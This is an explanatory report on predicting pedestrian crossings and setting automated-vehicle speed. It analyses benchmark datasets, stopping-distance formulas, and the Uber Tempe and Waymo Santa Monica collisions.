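Much of the research on crossing prediction uses two dashcam video datasets, PIE and JAAD. PIE contains more than six hours of daytime driving in Toronto, with 1,842 labelled pedestrians. JAAD contains 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds from North America and Europe. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), PIE labels the intention to cross separately from the act, which distinguishes someone waiting for a gap from someone waiting for a bus.

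Vinkestijn and You compared people in the PIE dataset who went on to cross with people who did not. Four seconds beforehand, 73% of the crossers had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of the others. Only 34% of the crossers were standing still, compared with 64% of the others. Movement towards the road hardly differed, at 38% and 30%, and became a useful sign only in the last two seconds.

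| Cue | What it can reveal | What it reveals late or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Position and distance to the kerb | Who could reach the lane soon | Who will actually step out, since most people near a kerb stay on the pavement |
| Speed and direction of movement | A crossing that is about to begin | A sudden run from standing; a turn back halfway |
| Head and body direction | A planned crossing, often several seconds ahead | A person who steps out without looking |
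| Phone in hand | Probable inattention | When the person will step out |
| Crosswalk, signal, other people crossing | A crossing where and when people usually cross | A crossing against the signal or between junctions |

Head direction is the best early cue, but it works least well for the pedestrians who most need help. Someone absorbed in a phone gives no sign of planning to cross, and a model trained on crossers who look at the road may underestimate the chance that this person will step out. Vinkestijn and You cite research in which more than 90% of pedestrians looked at the approaching car at crosswalks without signals, but at the signalised crossings in Montreal and Quebec City, most people did not look at traffic before crossing.

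No cue gives much warning that a pedestrian will turn back partway across, because a person who drops a bag or notices a car late has not planned to. The usual benchmark does not test for this, since it covers only predictions of whether a person will start to cross.

### Scores on recorded video

In that benchmark, a model receives 0.53 s of video and predicts whether the person will start crossing 1 to 2 s later. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Precision is the share of predicted crossings that happened, so low precision means many false alarms. Recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted, so low recall means many missed crossings.

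| Model | Test videos | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and Akhloufi, trained on each dataset separately | PIE | 93% | 86% | 88% |
| The same | JAAD | 89% | 65% | 82% |
| Landry and Akhloufi, one model trained on both, without vehicle speed | PIE | 88% | 81% | 74% |
| The same | JAAD | 89% | 70% | 62% |

Other recent models have similar scores. On JAAD, *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) reports 91% accuracy, and *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports 93%.

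These figures overstate how well the models predict crossing. *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network* (2025) counts 495 people in JAAD who cross, 191 who do not, and 2,100 bystanders with no intention of crossing, so a program that always answered "no" would be right for 82% of them. Without the bystanders, the multi-context model's accuracy falls from 93% to 74%. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) reports that a general video model with no training for the task reached 73% on the same subset.

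Scores also fall as models predict further ahead. Vinkestijn and You combined a conventional model, which uses position and speed, with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. On PIE, the combination was right 84% of the time 3 s ahead and 81% of the time 4 s ahead. About 73% of the people in those tests did not cross, so always predicting "won't cross" would have scored only 8 to 11 percentage points lower.

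Performance drops much further in unfamiliar places. Vinkestijn and You took models trained only on PIE and tested them on JAAD. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a person who crossed than to one who did not, where 0.5 is chance. For predictions 3 s ahead, their combination fell from 0.89 on PIE to 0.57 on JAAD. The five earlier models they tested scored between 0.27 and 0.56 on JAAD at 3 and 4 s. JAAD has only 59 test cases at 4 s, so the exact values are uncertain, but no model came close to its score on PIE.

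### Forecasting several paths

A forecast of where a pedestrian will be is more useful to a vehicle's planner than a yes-or-no prediction of whether they will step out. Researchers usually score a forecast by its average distance from the true path and its distance from the person's true position at the end. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) used drone recordings of one intersection in Aachen, Germany. Its best model forecast the next 2.4 s of a person's movement from the previous 1.6 s, with an average error of 0.18 m and a final error of 0.49 m.

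Such averages can be low even when a few predictions are dangerously wrong. Suppose a model predicts where 100 people will be in 2.4 s. Its error is 0.2 m for 95 of them, but it expects the other five to stand still when they actually run at 2.5 m/s. Those five end up 6 m from where the model placed them, yet the average final error is still 0.49 m. Avineri and colleagues therefore also counted errors above 1 m. Penalising large errors more heavily in training cut the number of final errors above 1 m by about 20%, and adding the time to collision and the location of crossing areas cut it by a further 6%.

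A pedestrian might either wait or go, and one predicted path cannot represent both, so many forecasting models predict six. A common test is Argoverse 2, which *PanguMotion* (2026) describes as 250,000 scenes from six cities, each with 5 s to observe and 6 s to predict. In *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), the closest of the six paths ended an average of 1.26 m from the true position. The test includes several kinds of road user, so this average is not specific to pedestrians.

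The planner does not know in advance which of the six paths will be closest. A second score adds a penalty of (1 − p)² to the final error, where p is the probability that the model gave to the closest path. That score was 1.87, so the penalty averaged 0.61, which corresponds to a probability of about 22%, compared with 17% if all six paths were equally likely. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE*, also describe predicting varied paths with reliable probabilities as a continuing challenge for pedestrians. Six paths may also leave out a one-in-200 dash into the road, which the planner needs to allow for.

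### Why good scores overstate usefulness

Pedestrians cross far more often in test sets than on a normal drive. If 28% of the people in the test set cross, a model with Landry and Akhloufi's scores on PIE wrongly predicts a crossing for about 5.6% of those who stay put. If a vehicle using that model passed 1,000 pedestrians and 10 of them stepped out, the model would detect about nine of the 10 and raise about 55 false alarms. Braking hard each time would annoy passengers and risk a rear-end collision, but responding only to near-certain predictions would miss more of the 10.

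In recorded video, the car's speed also helps predict whether a pedestrian will cross. When Vinkestijn and You gave the vision-language model no guidance except the car's speed, it predicted crossings 3 s ahead almost as well as with all seven of their cues (0.81 against 0.83 on the scale where 0.5 is chance). Removing vehicle speed from Landry and Akhloufi's model lowered its recall on PIE from 88% to 76%. This is probably because human drivers slow down for people they expect to cross, so the car's speed partly reflects the driver's judgement. An automated vehicle that is still deciding whether to slow down doesn't have this clue.

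The benchmark also leaves out some of the most dangerous errors. It includes only people who were visible for 0.53 s, at least 1 s before crossing, so it excludes a child who runs out from behind a van half a second after coming into view. Wang and colleagues note that recorded data contain few safety-critical situations of any kind, which leaves models few examples to learn from.

PIE also has no night clips, and JAAD has 3 out of 347, according to *NightSteps* (Takken and You, 2026). Their dataset uses night driving footage from Amsterdam, Tokyo, Hong Kong, New York, Madrid and Buenos Aires. Human viewers predicted crossings in its clips with 88% accuracy, ChatGPT with 79% and Gemini with 60%. Takken and You did not test specialised crossing models. They kept only footage in which pedestrians were clearly visible, so a vehicle on a dark road faces a harder task.

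### The Uber crash in Tempe

At almost 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a lit street away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the modified Volvo SUV at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with a human operator at the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the federal investigators' report, reconstructs how the software interpreted her.

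| Seconds before impact | Classification | Assumed path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
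| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

Radar detected the pedestrian in the dark 5.6 s before impact, although she became visible in the camera recordings only about 2 s before. The system failed to classify her consistently and to predict her path. Uber's software predicted paths from an object's past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it never built up evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Even if it had recognised her as a pedestrian, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross, because it did not give that goal to people away from crosswalks. To infer from her movement that she was crossing,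 it would have had to classify her as a pedestrian continuously.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 s before impact but delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. Uber relied on the operator to step in, but she had been looking down towards her phone. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if doing so could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

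Braking immediately at that point would have been too late to avoid her. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 7 m/s². Under those limits, braking 1.2 s before impact would have cut the impact speed only to about 35 mph (56 km/h). With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph (37 km/h), which is far more survivable.

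The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and the woman's decision to cross there among the contributing factors. It also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that keeps an object's past positions when its classification changes and treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe, and left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. It limited test speeds to 25 mph and reported no increase in false alarms at those speeds. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than 4 s before the original moment of impact, which prevented the collision.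 Uber ran this simulation itself on a crash it already understood, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians.

### Waiting for a prediction or preparing for anyone

In 2018, Uber's software slowed for a person only when it predicted that their path would meet the vehicle's. This approach keeps traffic moving and limits false alarms, but it depends on every earlier step being correct. If the software misclassifies a pedestrian or assigns them no goal, it may not predict a collision until it is too late to avoid one.

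The alternative is to prepare for anyone who could physically reach the lane, whatever they seem to intend. An automated vehicle travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 7 m/s², can stop in time only if it is at least about 1.5 s away from the pedestrian at its current speed. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time, so the vehicle would have to slow for every person within 4.5 m of its path. On many city streets, that means everyone on the nearer pavement. At 30 km/h the distance is still 3.3 m. Applied strictly, this rule would force a vehicle to drive very slowly along any busy street.

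A workable design probably uses physical reach to determine whom the vehicle must be ready for, and prediction to determine how strongly it prepares for each of them. The scores above support using prediction to add caution, for example by slowing earlier for someone who is looking for a gap. They do not support using it to rule anyone out, since Landry and Akhloufi's model missed about one crosser in eight even on familiar streets. False alarms matter less in such a design, because the vehicle can respond to a doubtful prediction by slowing slightly.

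In Tempe, a vehicle prepared for anyone who could reach its lane would not have needed to classify the woman. She was already in the road 2.6 s before impact, when the SUV was about 50 m away. Even with Uber's original braking limits, the SUV could have stopped in about 42 m.

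## Setting speed and braking for a pedestrian who may step out

An automated vehicle has to decide how much to slow down for each person who could reach its lane. Its planner can allow for the most dangerous movement the person could make, weigh the chance of a collision against the delay, or follow fixed rules. The planner also has to allow for people hidden from the sensors, such as someone behind a parked van.

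### Stopping within the visible distance

If a vehicle can see d metres of clear road ahead, its whole stopping distance has to fit within d. Setting the stopping distance v·t + v²/2a equal to d gives a quadratic equation, v² + 2at·v − 2ad = 0. Its positive solution is the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop in time:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

The table gives this speed for a dry road (braking at 7 m/s²) and a wet one (4 m/s²).

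| Visible distance | Response time 0.5 s, dry | Response time 0.5 s, wet | Response time 1.5 s, dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 17 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h | 26 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 39 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 30 m | 62 km/h | 49 km/h | 45 km/h |

A quick response matters most when the view ahead is short. With 5 m of visible road, a vehicle that responds in 0.5 s can go almost twice as fast as one that takes 1.5 s and still stop in time.

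Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to keep to a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. German law has a similar rule and also requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake so that they do not endanger children, older people or people who need help.

The rule covers only things that are already in the road when they come into view. On a street lined with parked cars, a driver may see 100 m of empty road while a child stands out of sight 1.5 m from the car's path.

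### The worst case beside a parked car

For someone hidden beside the road, the sideways distance matters more. Suppose a person comes into view s metres from the edge of the vehicle's path and moves towards it at speed u. They reach the path after s/u seconds. The vehicle can stop if its time gap is at least t + v/2a. If the gap is shorter than s/u, the front of the vehicle has already gone by when the person arrives. To rule out a frontal collision whenever the person steps out, the vehicle needs t + v/2a to be no longer than s/u, which gives

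v ≤ 2a(s/u − t)

With a response time of 0.5 s on a dry road, a vehicle passing 1.5 m from the hiding place could safely travel at up to 29 km/h if it had to allow only for people walking at 1.4 m/s. For someone hurrying at 2 m/s, the limit drops to 13 km/h. For someone running at 3 m/s, there is no safe speed, because the runner reaches the vehicle's path in the 0.5 s that the vehicle needs to respond. If the vehicle passes a metre farther from the hiding place, the limit for the runner becomes 17 km/h. On a wide street, a planner may therefore reduce the risk more by moving the vehicle over than by slowing it down.

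A person's reachable area is the set of places they could get to within a given time. A planner that uses reachable areas chooses only speeds and paths that keep the vehicle out of them, or that let it stop before entering. This guarantees that the front of the vehicle will not hit anyone who moves no faster than the planner assumes, as long as the sensors detect the person at once and the brakes work as expected. A person can still run into the side of the vehicle.

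Driving slowly enough to guarantee stopping for a pedestrian who steps out makes trips longer. A 200 m street with parked cars on both sides takes 24 s at 30 km/h and 42 s at 17 km/h, so ten such streets would add about three minutes. Drivers stuck behind the vehicle may also try to overtake it, which creates a new danger for anyone crossing.

### Weighing the chance against the delay

Instead of ruling out every collision, a planner can choose the speed with the lowest expected cost:

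expected cost = chance of a collision × harm it would do + cost of the delay

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. With a response time of 0.5 s, a car travelling at 50 km/h would hit the pedestrian at 44 km/h, while a car travelling at 30 km/h would stop after 9.1 m. Slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h for the van and speeding up again adds about 1.6 s to the trip.

An adult hit at 44 km/h has roughly a 40% risk of serious injury. If someone steps out and would be hit at that speed on one pass in 10,000, slowing down prevents one serious injury in every 25,000 passes and adds about 11 hours of delay over those passes. If this happens on one pass in a million, the delay per serious injury prevented is about 1,100 hours. Few people would object to slowing down in the first case. The second is harder to decide, and the designer has to settle it by putting a value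 on people's time and on injuries.

This method causes the least delay for a given level of safety if the probabilities are right, but it doesn't guarantee safety in any single encounter. Hardly anyone has measured these probabilities, and none of the roadside counts recorded how often people emerge from behind obstacles. A planner that used one average probability of someone emerging from behind a parked van would drive too fast past a school in the morning and too slowly through an industrial estate at night.

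### Imagined pedestrians

Both methods require a pedestrian to plan for. Where something blocks the view, the planner can insert an imagined one, usually at the edge of the hidden area and about to step out, and treat them as real until the sensors show that nobody is there.

Whether the planner can guarantee avoiding a frontal collision depends on how it handles the imagined pedestrian. If it allows for the whole area that pedestrian could reach, the vehicle will avoid a frontal collision with a real person who emerges there within the assumed speed. If it gives the imagined pedestrian a small probability, the vehicle will only slow down a little. The delay depends on how many imagined pedestrians the planner creates, and a street with 40 parked cars could have 40 of them.

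Memory and context can reduce that number. If the sensors showed an empty gap between two parked cars a second ago, someone running at 3 m/s can have moved at most 3 m into it since. The planner can also vary the probability with context, because a child is more likely to get out of a car that has just stopped outside a school than one that has stood empty overnight.

A planner cannot rely on hidden pedestrians to compensate for a poor view. In *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports*, Che, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 33 people cross in front of automated trucks in a virtual container port. When something partly blocked the view, participants waited longer and accepted larger gaps, but the post-encroachment time was still shorter.

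### Rule-based limits

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, turns common-sense driving rules into formulas. The vehicle must keep a safe distance from others, take care where visibility is limited, never force its way through because it has priority, and avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. For a pedestrian standing in the lane ahead, the safe distance is

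v·t + ½g·t² + (v + g·t)²/2b

where g is the most the vehicle might accelerate before it responds, and b is the braking it commits to. At 50 km/h, with t = 0.5 s, g = 2 m/s² and b = 7 m/s², the distance is 23 m. If the vehicle commits only to braking at 4 m/s², the distance is 35 m. The choice of b alone therefore decides whether the vehicle starts to respond 12 m earlier or later.

RSS guarantees that a vehicle following its rules will not cause a collision, as the rules define cause, and that nobody would collide if everyone followed them. The vehicle may still hit a child who runs faster than its designer assumed. The assumed speed also affects delay, because a vehicle designed for slower pedestrians can drive faster.

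The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions a safety model has to make about other road users in common situations, such as their highest speed, strongest acceleration and response time. It leaves the values to developers and regulators. Two vehicles can therefore both conform and still behave very differently, so judging a vehicle requires knowing the values it uses as well as whether it conforms. For example, when passing 2.5 m from a spot that could hide a pedestrian, with a response time of 0.5 s, a vehicle that assumes pedestrians move at up to 1.5 m/s could do 59 km/h under the formula above, while one that assumes 3 m/s could do 17 km/h.

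### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of Friday 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo Jaguar I-Pace let a passenger out at a stop sign in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the empty car then turned left and drove north along 24th Street. It was about 8:30, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went towards the front of her car and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its front right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the far kerb. A Waymo assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the Waymo to the side of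 the road. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding inside the 15 mph stretch. That is possible, but the published figures do not establish it. If the car left the stretch at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph 8 m later, it accelerated at a gentle 0.8 m/s².

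The official descriptions of the scene differ. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened its investigation, says that there were several double-parked vehicles and that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from the car and a school camera, describes a queue of vehicles. NHTSA also notes that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. On either account, a careful observer had good reason to expect children on foot.

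### Checking Waymo's figures

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB account gives no impact speed, so both figures rely on Waymo's own account.

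The two figures are at least consistent. At an assumed 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m. The modelled human therefore began braking 2.3 m closer to the girl, which a car at 17 mph covers in 0.3 s. That is a modest and quite believable advantage for a computer over an attentive person.

The girl would also still have been in the path of the slower-reacting driver. Braking at 7 m/s², that car would have reached her about 0.2 s sooner. If she was running at 3 m/s, she would have been about 0.6 m less far across the road, and the car was about 1.9 m wide.

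A car that hits a pedestrian at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. Monfort and Mueller estimate that for people aged 16 and over, the risk of serious injury reaches 10% at just above 14 mph.

Approaching more slowly would have made a bigger difference than reacting faster. From 10 mph (16 km/h), a car braking fully stops in 1.4 m. If the car had been travelling at that speed, and had been the same distance away when the girl appeared, it would have stopped at least 2 m short of her. The modelled human would also have stopped before reaching her, despite responding 0.3 s later.

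Even at 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped before hitting her. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, while 15² is 225, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph was more than it needed to stop from 15 mph. This holds for any braking rate, as long as the car brakes equally hard from both speeds, and for any response time, because a slower car covers less ground before it brakes. The modelled human driver would still have hit her from 15 mph, at between 9 and 10 mph with a response time of 0.6 to 0.8 s.

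By Waymo's own figures, a car that had kept to the speed limit of the stretch of road it had just left would not have hit her. That does not prove the car was going too fast. Almost any collision looks avoidable once someone knows where the pedestrian appeared, so a fair test has to use only what the car could have known beforehand.

### The human behind the 14 mph figure

Waymo's statement does not name its model, but it is very probably NIEON. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reproduces the statement's link on "peer-reviewed model", which goes to a Waymo page about NIEON. The name stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, whom Waymo (2022) describes as always attentive and never distracted or tired.

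Older models give drivers a fixed response time. In an influential 2000 review, Marc Green proposed 0.7 to 0.75 s for an event the driver expects, 1.25 s for an unexpected one and 1.5 s for a sudden intrusion. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping also uses a fixed time. Real drivers' response times vary with the situation. In four simulator experiments in which the vehicle ahead braked without warning, average response times ranged from about 1 s to more than 3 s, mostly because the danger developed at different rates.

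NIEON treats a response as a change of belief. The driver expects the normal thing to happen, such as the car ahead driving on. Evidence against that builds up until the driver gives up the expectation and acts. Analysts watch video of a conflict and mark the moment of the first surprising evidence, then the moment when the danger has become clear. The time between the two is called the ramp-up time. For 36 crashes and near-crashes in which alert drivers came up behind another vehicle, Waymo's researchers fitted the line

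response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time

A driver responds after 0.63 s if the danger is clear all at once, and after 1.1 s if it takes a second to become clear. When applied to the four simulator experiments, the line through these two points explained 62% of the variation in their average response times. That is a reasonable result, but four averages are a small test.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, the modelled driver brakes with a deceleration that rises by 30 m/s² each second, up to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The model also tries swerving to each side while braking, and discards swerves that would leave the road or hit something fixed. If the driver brakes this way instead of at a steady 7 m/s², the two impact speeds in Santa Monica imply a 0.25 s difference in response time, so the check above does not depend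 much on the assumed braking. The modelled driver would have hit the girl at almost the moment the brakes reached full force.

Waymo has fitted separate response times for other types of conflict, and it did not say in its statement on Santa Monica which one it used. If the line for rear-end conflicts applied and the girl came into view all at once, the attentive driver would have responded after 0.63 s. The car would then have been about 6 m from her when she appeared, which it would cover in 0.8 s at 17 mph. A driver who took longer than that to respond, such as one with Green's 1.5 s, would have hit her at 17 mph without braking. In that respect, 14 mph is a low estimate of the speed at which an ordinary person would have hit her from the same position.

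Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. A third-party engineering firm reconstructed the crashes, and Waymo then simulated its own software in place of one of the drivers. In 16 cases, the software had to respond urgently to someone else's surprising action. It avoided 12 of the 16 collisions, and NIEON avoided 10. Compared with the original crashes, the risk of serious injury fell by 93% with Waymo's software and by 84% with NIEON.

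Waymo ran these simulations itself and covered only 16 events, so they provide little evidence about rare failures. They do show that an attentive human driver is a demanding benchmark for reactions, though Scanlon and colleagues point out that no human driver is always attentive.

NIEON sets a much lower standard for what comes before the emergency. The modelled driver has the same speed and position as the automated vehicle until the conflict begins. Scanlon and colleagues chose this to isolate the driver's response. In Santa Monica, the "fully attentive human driver" approached the queue at 17 mph because the Waymo did. The 14 mph figure therefore cannot show whether a good driver would have approached more slowly.

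### Would a careful driver have slowed down?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that a careful and competent driver adjusts to the risks of a place before anyone appears. He says a driver should expect a child to come out between stopped cars during school drop-off, because this is an ordinary event. Koopman accepts that models like NIEON are useful, but says they do not cover a driver's negligence in failing to adjust to such risks beforehand.

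Koopman added in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. A careful driver might also have avoided the street at that hour. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, called on Waymo to release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Waymo argues that its car did what could be expected of it, because it was driving 8 mph under the limit, detected the girl at once, and hit her at less than half the speed that an attentive human driver would have. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit, while many people in school zones do not, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

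Both arguments can be right, because they compare the Waymo with different drivers. Many drivers on that street might have been going faster than 17 mph, and almost none would have braked as quickly. But a benchmark of careful driving should not include drivers who speed past schools.

The short delay from slowing down also supports Koopman's argument. If the queue was about 35 m long, passing it at 15 mph would have taken 0.6 s longer than at 17 mph. Passing it at 10 mph would have taken about 3 s longer, but the car could then have stopped for this child. The warning signs were available beforehand: the time of day, the school where the car had just stopped, the children, the crossing guard and the 15 mph stretch. A planner that gave any reasonable probability to a child stepping out would have slowed to 10 mph despite the 3 s delay.

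The best evidence against this would be data on how fast careful drivers pass that queue in the morning. If drivers with clean records typically pass it at 17 mph or more, the Waymo was no less cautious than they are. Neither Waymo nor Koopman has published such a comparison.

### A benchmark that can anticipate

Five months after the collision, Waymo introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON. Waymo (2026) presents ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver" and says it can also model how such a driver anticipates a risk and stays out of a conflict. Such a model could, in principle, answer Koopman's objection, because it could simulate the driver's choice of speed on the approach.

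*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver that judges other vehicles by their size in the eye and by looming, the rate at which that size grows. It cannot detect very slow looming. From this information it predicts many possible futures for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those in which that vehicle obeys the usual rules. It keeps to its plan while things go roughly as expected. When enough surprise has built up, it considers a limited number of new plans and picks the one that best combines safety, progress and smooth driving.

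Schumann and colleagues compared a simulated driver with human drivers in three conflicts: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car failing to yield at a junction. They tuned the settings by hand on the first two and kept them unchanged for the third. The simulated driver reproduced much of what people did, including when they responded and whether they braked or swerved.

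None of the three conflicts involved a pedestrian, and all three test how a driver responds after another vehicle does something surprising. ReD's weight on rule-abiding behaviour keeps the simulated driver from treating every car in the next lane as a threat, but a careful driver outside a school would not expect children to obey the rules. Before ReD can be used to settle a case like Santa Monica, it needs to be tested against people driving past hidden pedestrians, with its expectations set to suit the place.

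### Careful and competent in law

British law sets a similar standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials must take into account when they decide whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

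British courts already use nearly the same phrase for human drivers. Someone drives carelessly if their driving falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, and courts take into account the circumstances the driver could be expected to know about. A person who had just dropped a passenger at a school gate at 8:30 on a weekday would know children were about. Under this standard, how the driver approaches the queue matters as much as how they brake, so it is closer to Koopman's test than to NIEON's.

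The Act sets that test as an aim for authorised vehicles as a whole, not for each collision, so a vehicle could meet the standard overall and still drive less carefully than a good human on a particular street. The Act also gives no speeds or response times. A developer seeking approval would still have to show what a careful and competent driver does beside a row of parked cars, and a model that begins only when the child appears leaves out the speed the driver chose beforehand.

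### What the investigators are examining

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January 2026, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's software. It is examining whether the car used appropriate caution close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. It is also examining how the software is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys the speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

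NHTSA later asked Waymo how it maps school zones and determines their speed limits, and how its cars recognise children and groups of children. It also requested video from the 30 seconds before contact, with the car's planned paths and its predictions for the people around it, and a list of relevant design changes over the past three years. The public text of Waymo's reply includes the questions but omits the answers.

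Those recordings could settle most of the dispute. They should show when any part of the girl first came into view, how fast the car was going in the 15 mph stretch, and whether the planner had accounted for a child it could not see. If the planned speed was the same as it would have been on an empty street, the software had not allowed for the drop-off. If the planner had already slowed the car for the queue, the dispute is over whether it had slowed the car enough.

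The NTSB has so far published only a preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, which names no probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a more advanced stage of investigation, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. That inquiry is about school buses and is separate from the Santa Monica case, but both concern whether the software drives differently where children are getting out of vehicles.

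## Yielding, and showing pedestrians that the vehicle will yield

When a vehicle slows for someone at the kerb, the person usually sees it slowing and uses that to decide whether to cross. A vehicle can therefore brake early enough to stop and still confuse people, because its braking is hard to see or because it seems to yield and then drives on.

### How people read a slowing vehicle

According to earlier research summarized by Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025) in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, pedestrians first look at a vehicle's speed, distance and driving style. If they are still in doubt, they look for eye contact or a wave from the driver, or they copy other pedestrians. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts also surveyed 212 people about crossing in front of driverless vehicles.

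Early braking is the clearest sign of yielding. According to *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), people understood an early slowdown as yielding, felt comfortable with it and started crossing sooner. The vehicle could then sometimes speed up again without stopping. Late, abrupt braking seemed aggressive to people and lowered their trust.

Human drivers mostly brake gently for pedestrians. *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* sorted real encounters by how hard the driver braked. Mild braking averaged 0.2 to 0.6 m/s² and happened at a time to collision of 3.2 to 6.3 s. Severe braking averaged 1.8 to 3.1 m/s² at 1.7 to 3.9 s. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), a virtual-reality experiment, used an emergency stop from 30 km/h at 5 m/s². A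 car braking this hard starts to slow only 1.7 s before it stops, and until then a pedestrian cannot tell it from a car that will not stop.

People may also judge how hard a car would have to brake to stop before the crossing. *Analysis of Pedestrian Street-Crossing Decision-Making Based on Vehicle Deceleration-Safety Gap* assumes that pedestrians take a low required deceleration as a sign that crossing is safe. The required deceleration is v²/2d for speed v and distance d, so a car 30 m away needs 1.2 m/s² from 30 km/h but 3.2 m/s² from 50 km/h. This rule predicts that, at equal time gaps, people will be warier of a faster car, but the gap experiments with cars at steady speed found the opposite. The rule probably fits zebra crossings, where people expect drivers to stop.

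### The shape of the braking

Two vehicles can start braking at the same point and stop at the same point, yet look quite different as they slow down. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* compared four ways of braking at two stopping distances, which people experienced both from the kerb and from a passenger seat. One was steady braking over 28 m. Another began strongly and then eased, so that pedestrians would notice the braking begin. A third began softly and ended strongly, to feel more gradual inside the vehicle.

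The table works out what these patterns mean for a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h. The speed and the strengths of braking are illustrative.

| Pattern over 28 m | Braking | Speed lost in the first second | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.2 m/s² throughout | 4.5 km/h | 6.7 s |
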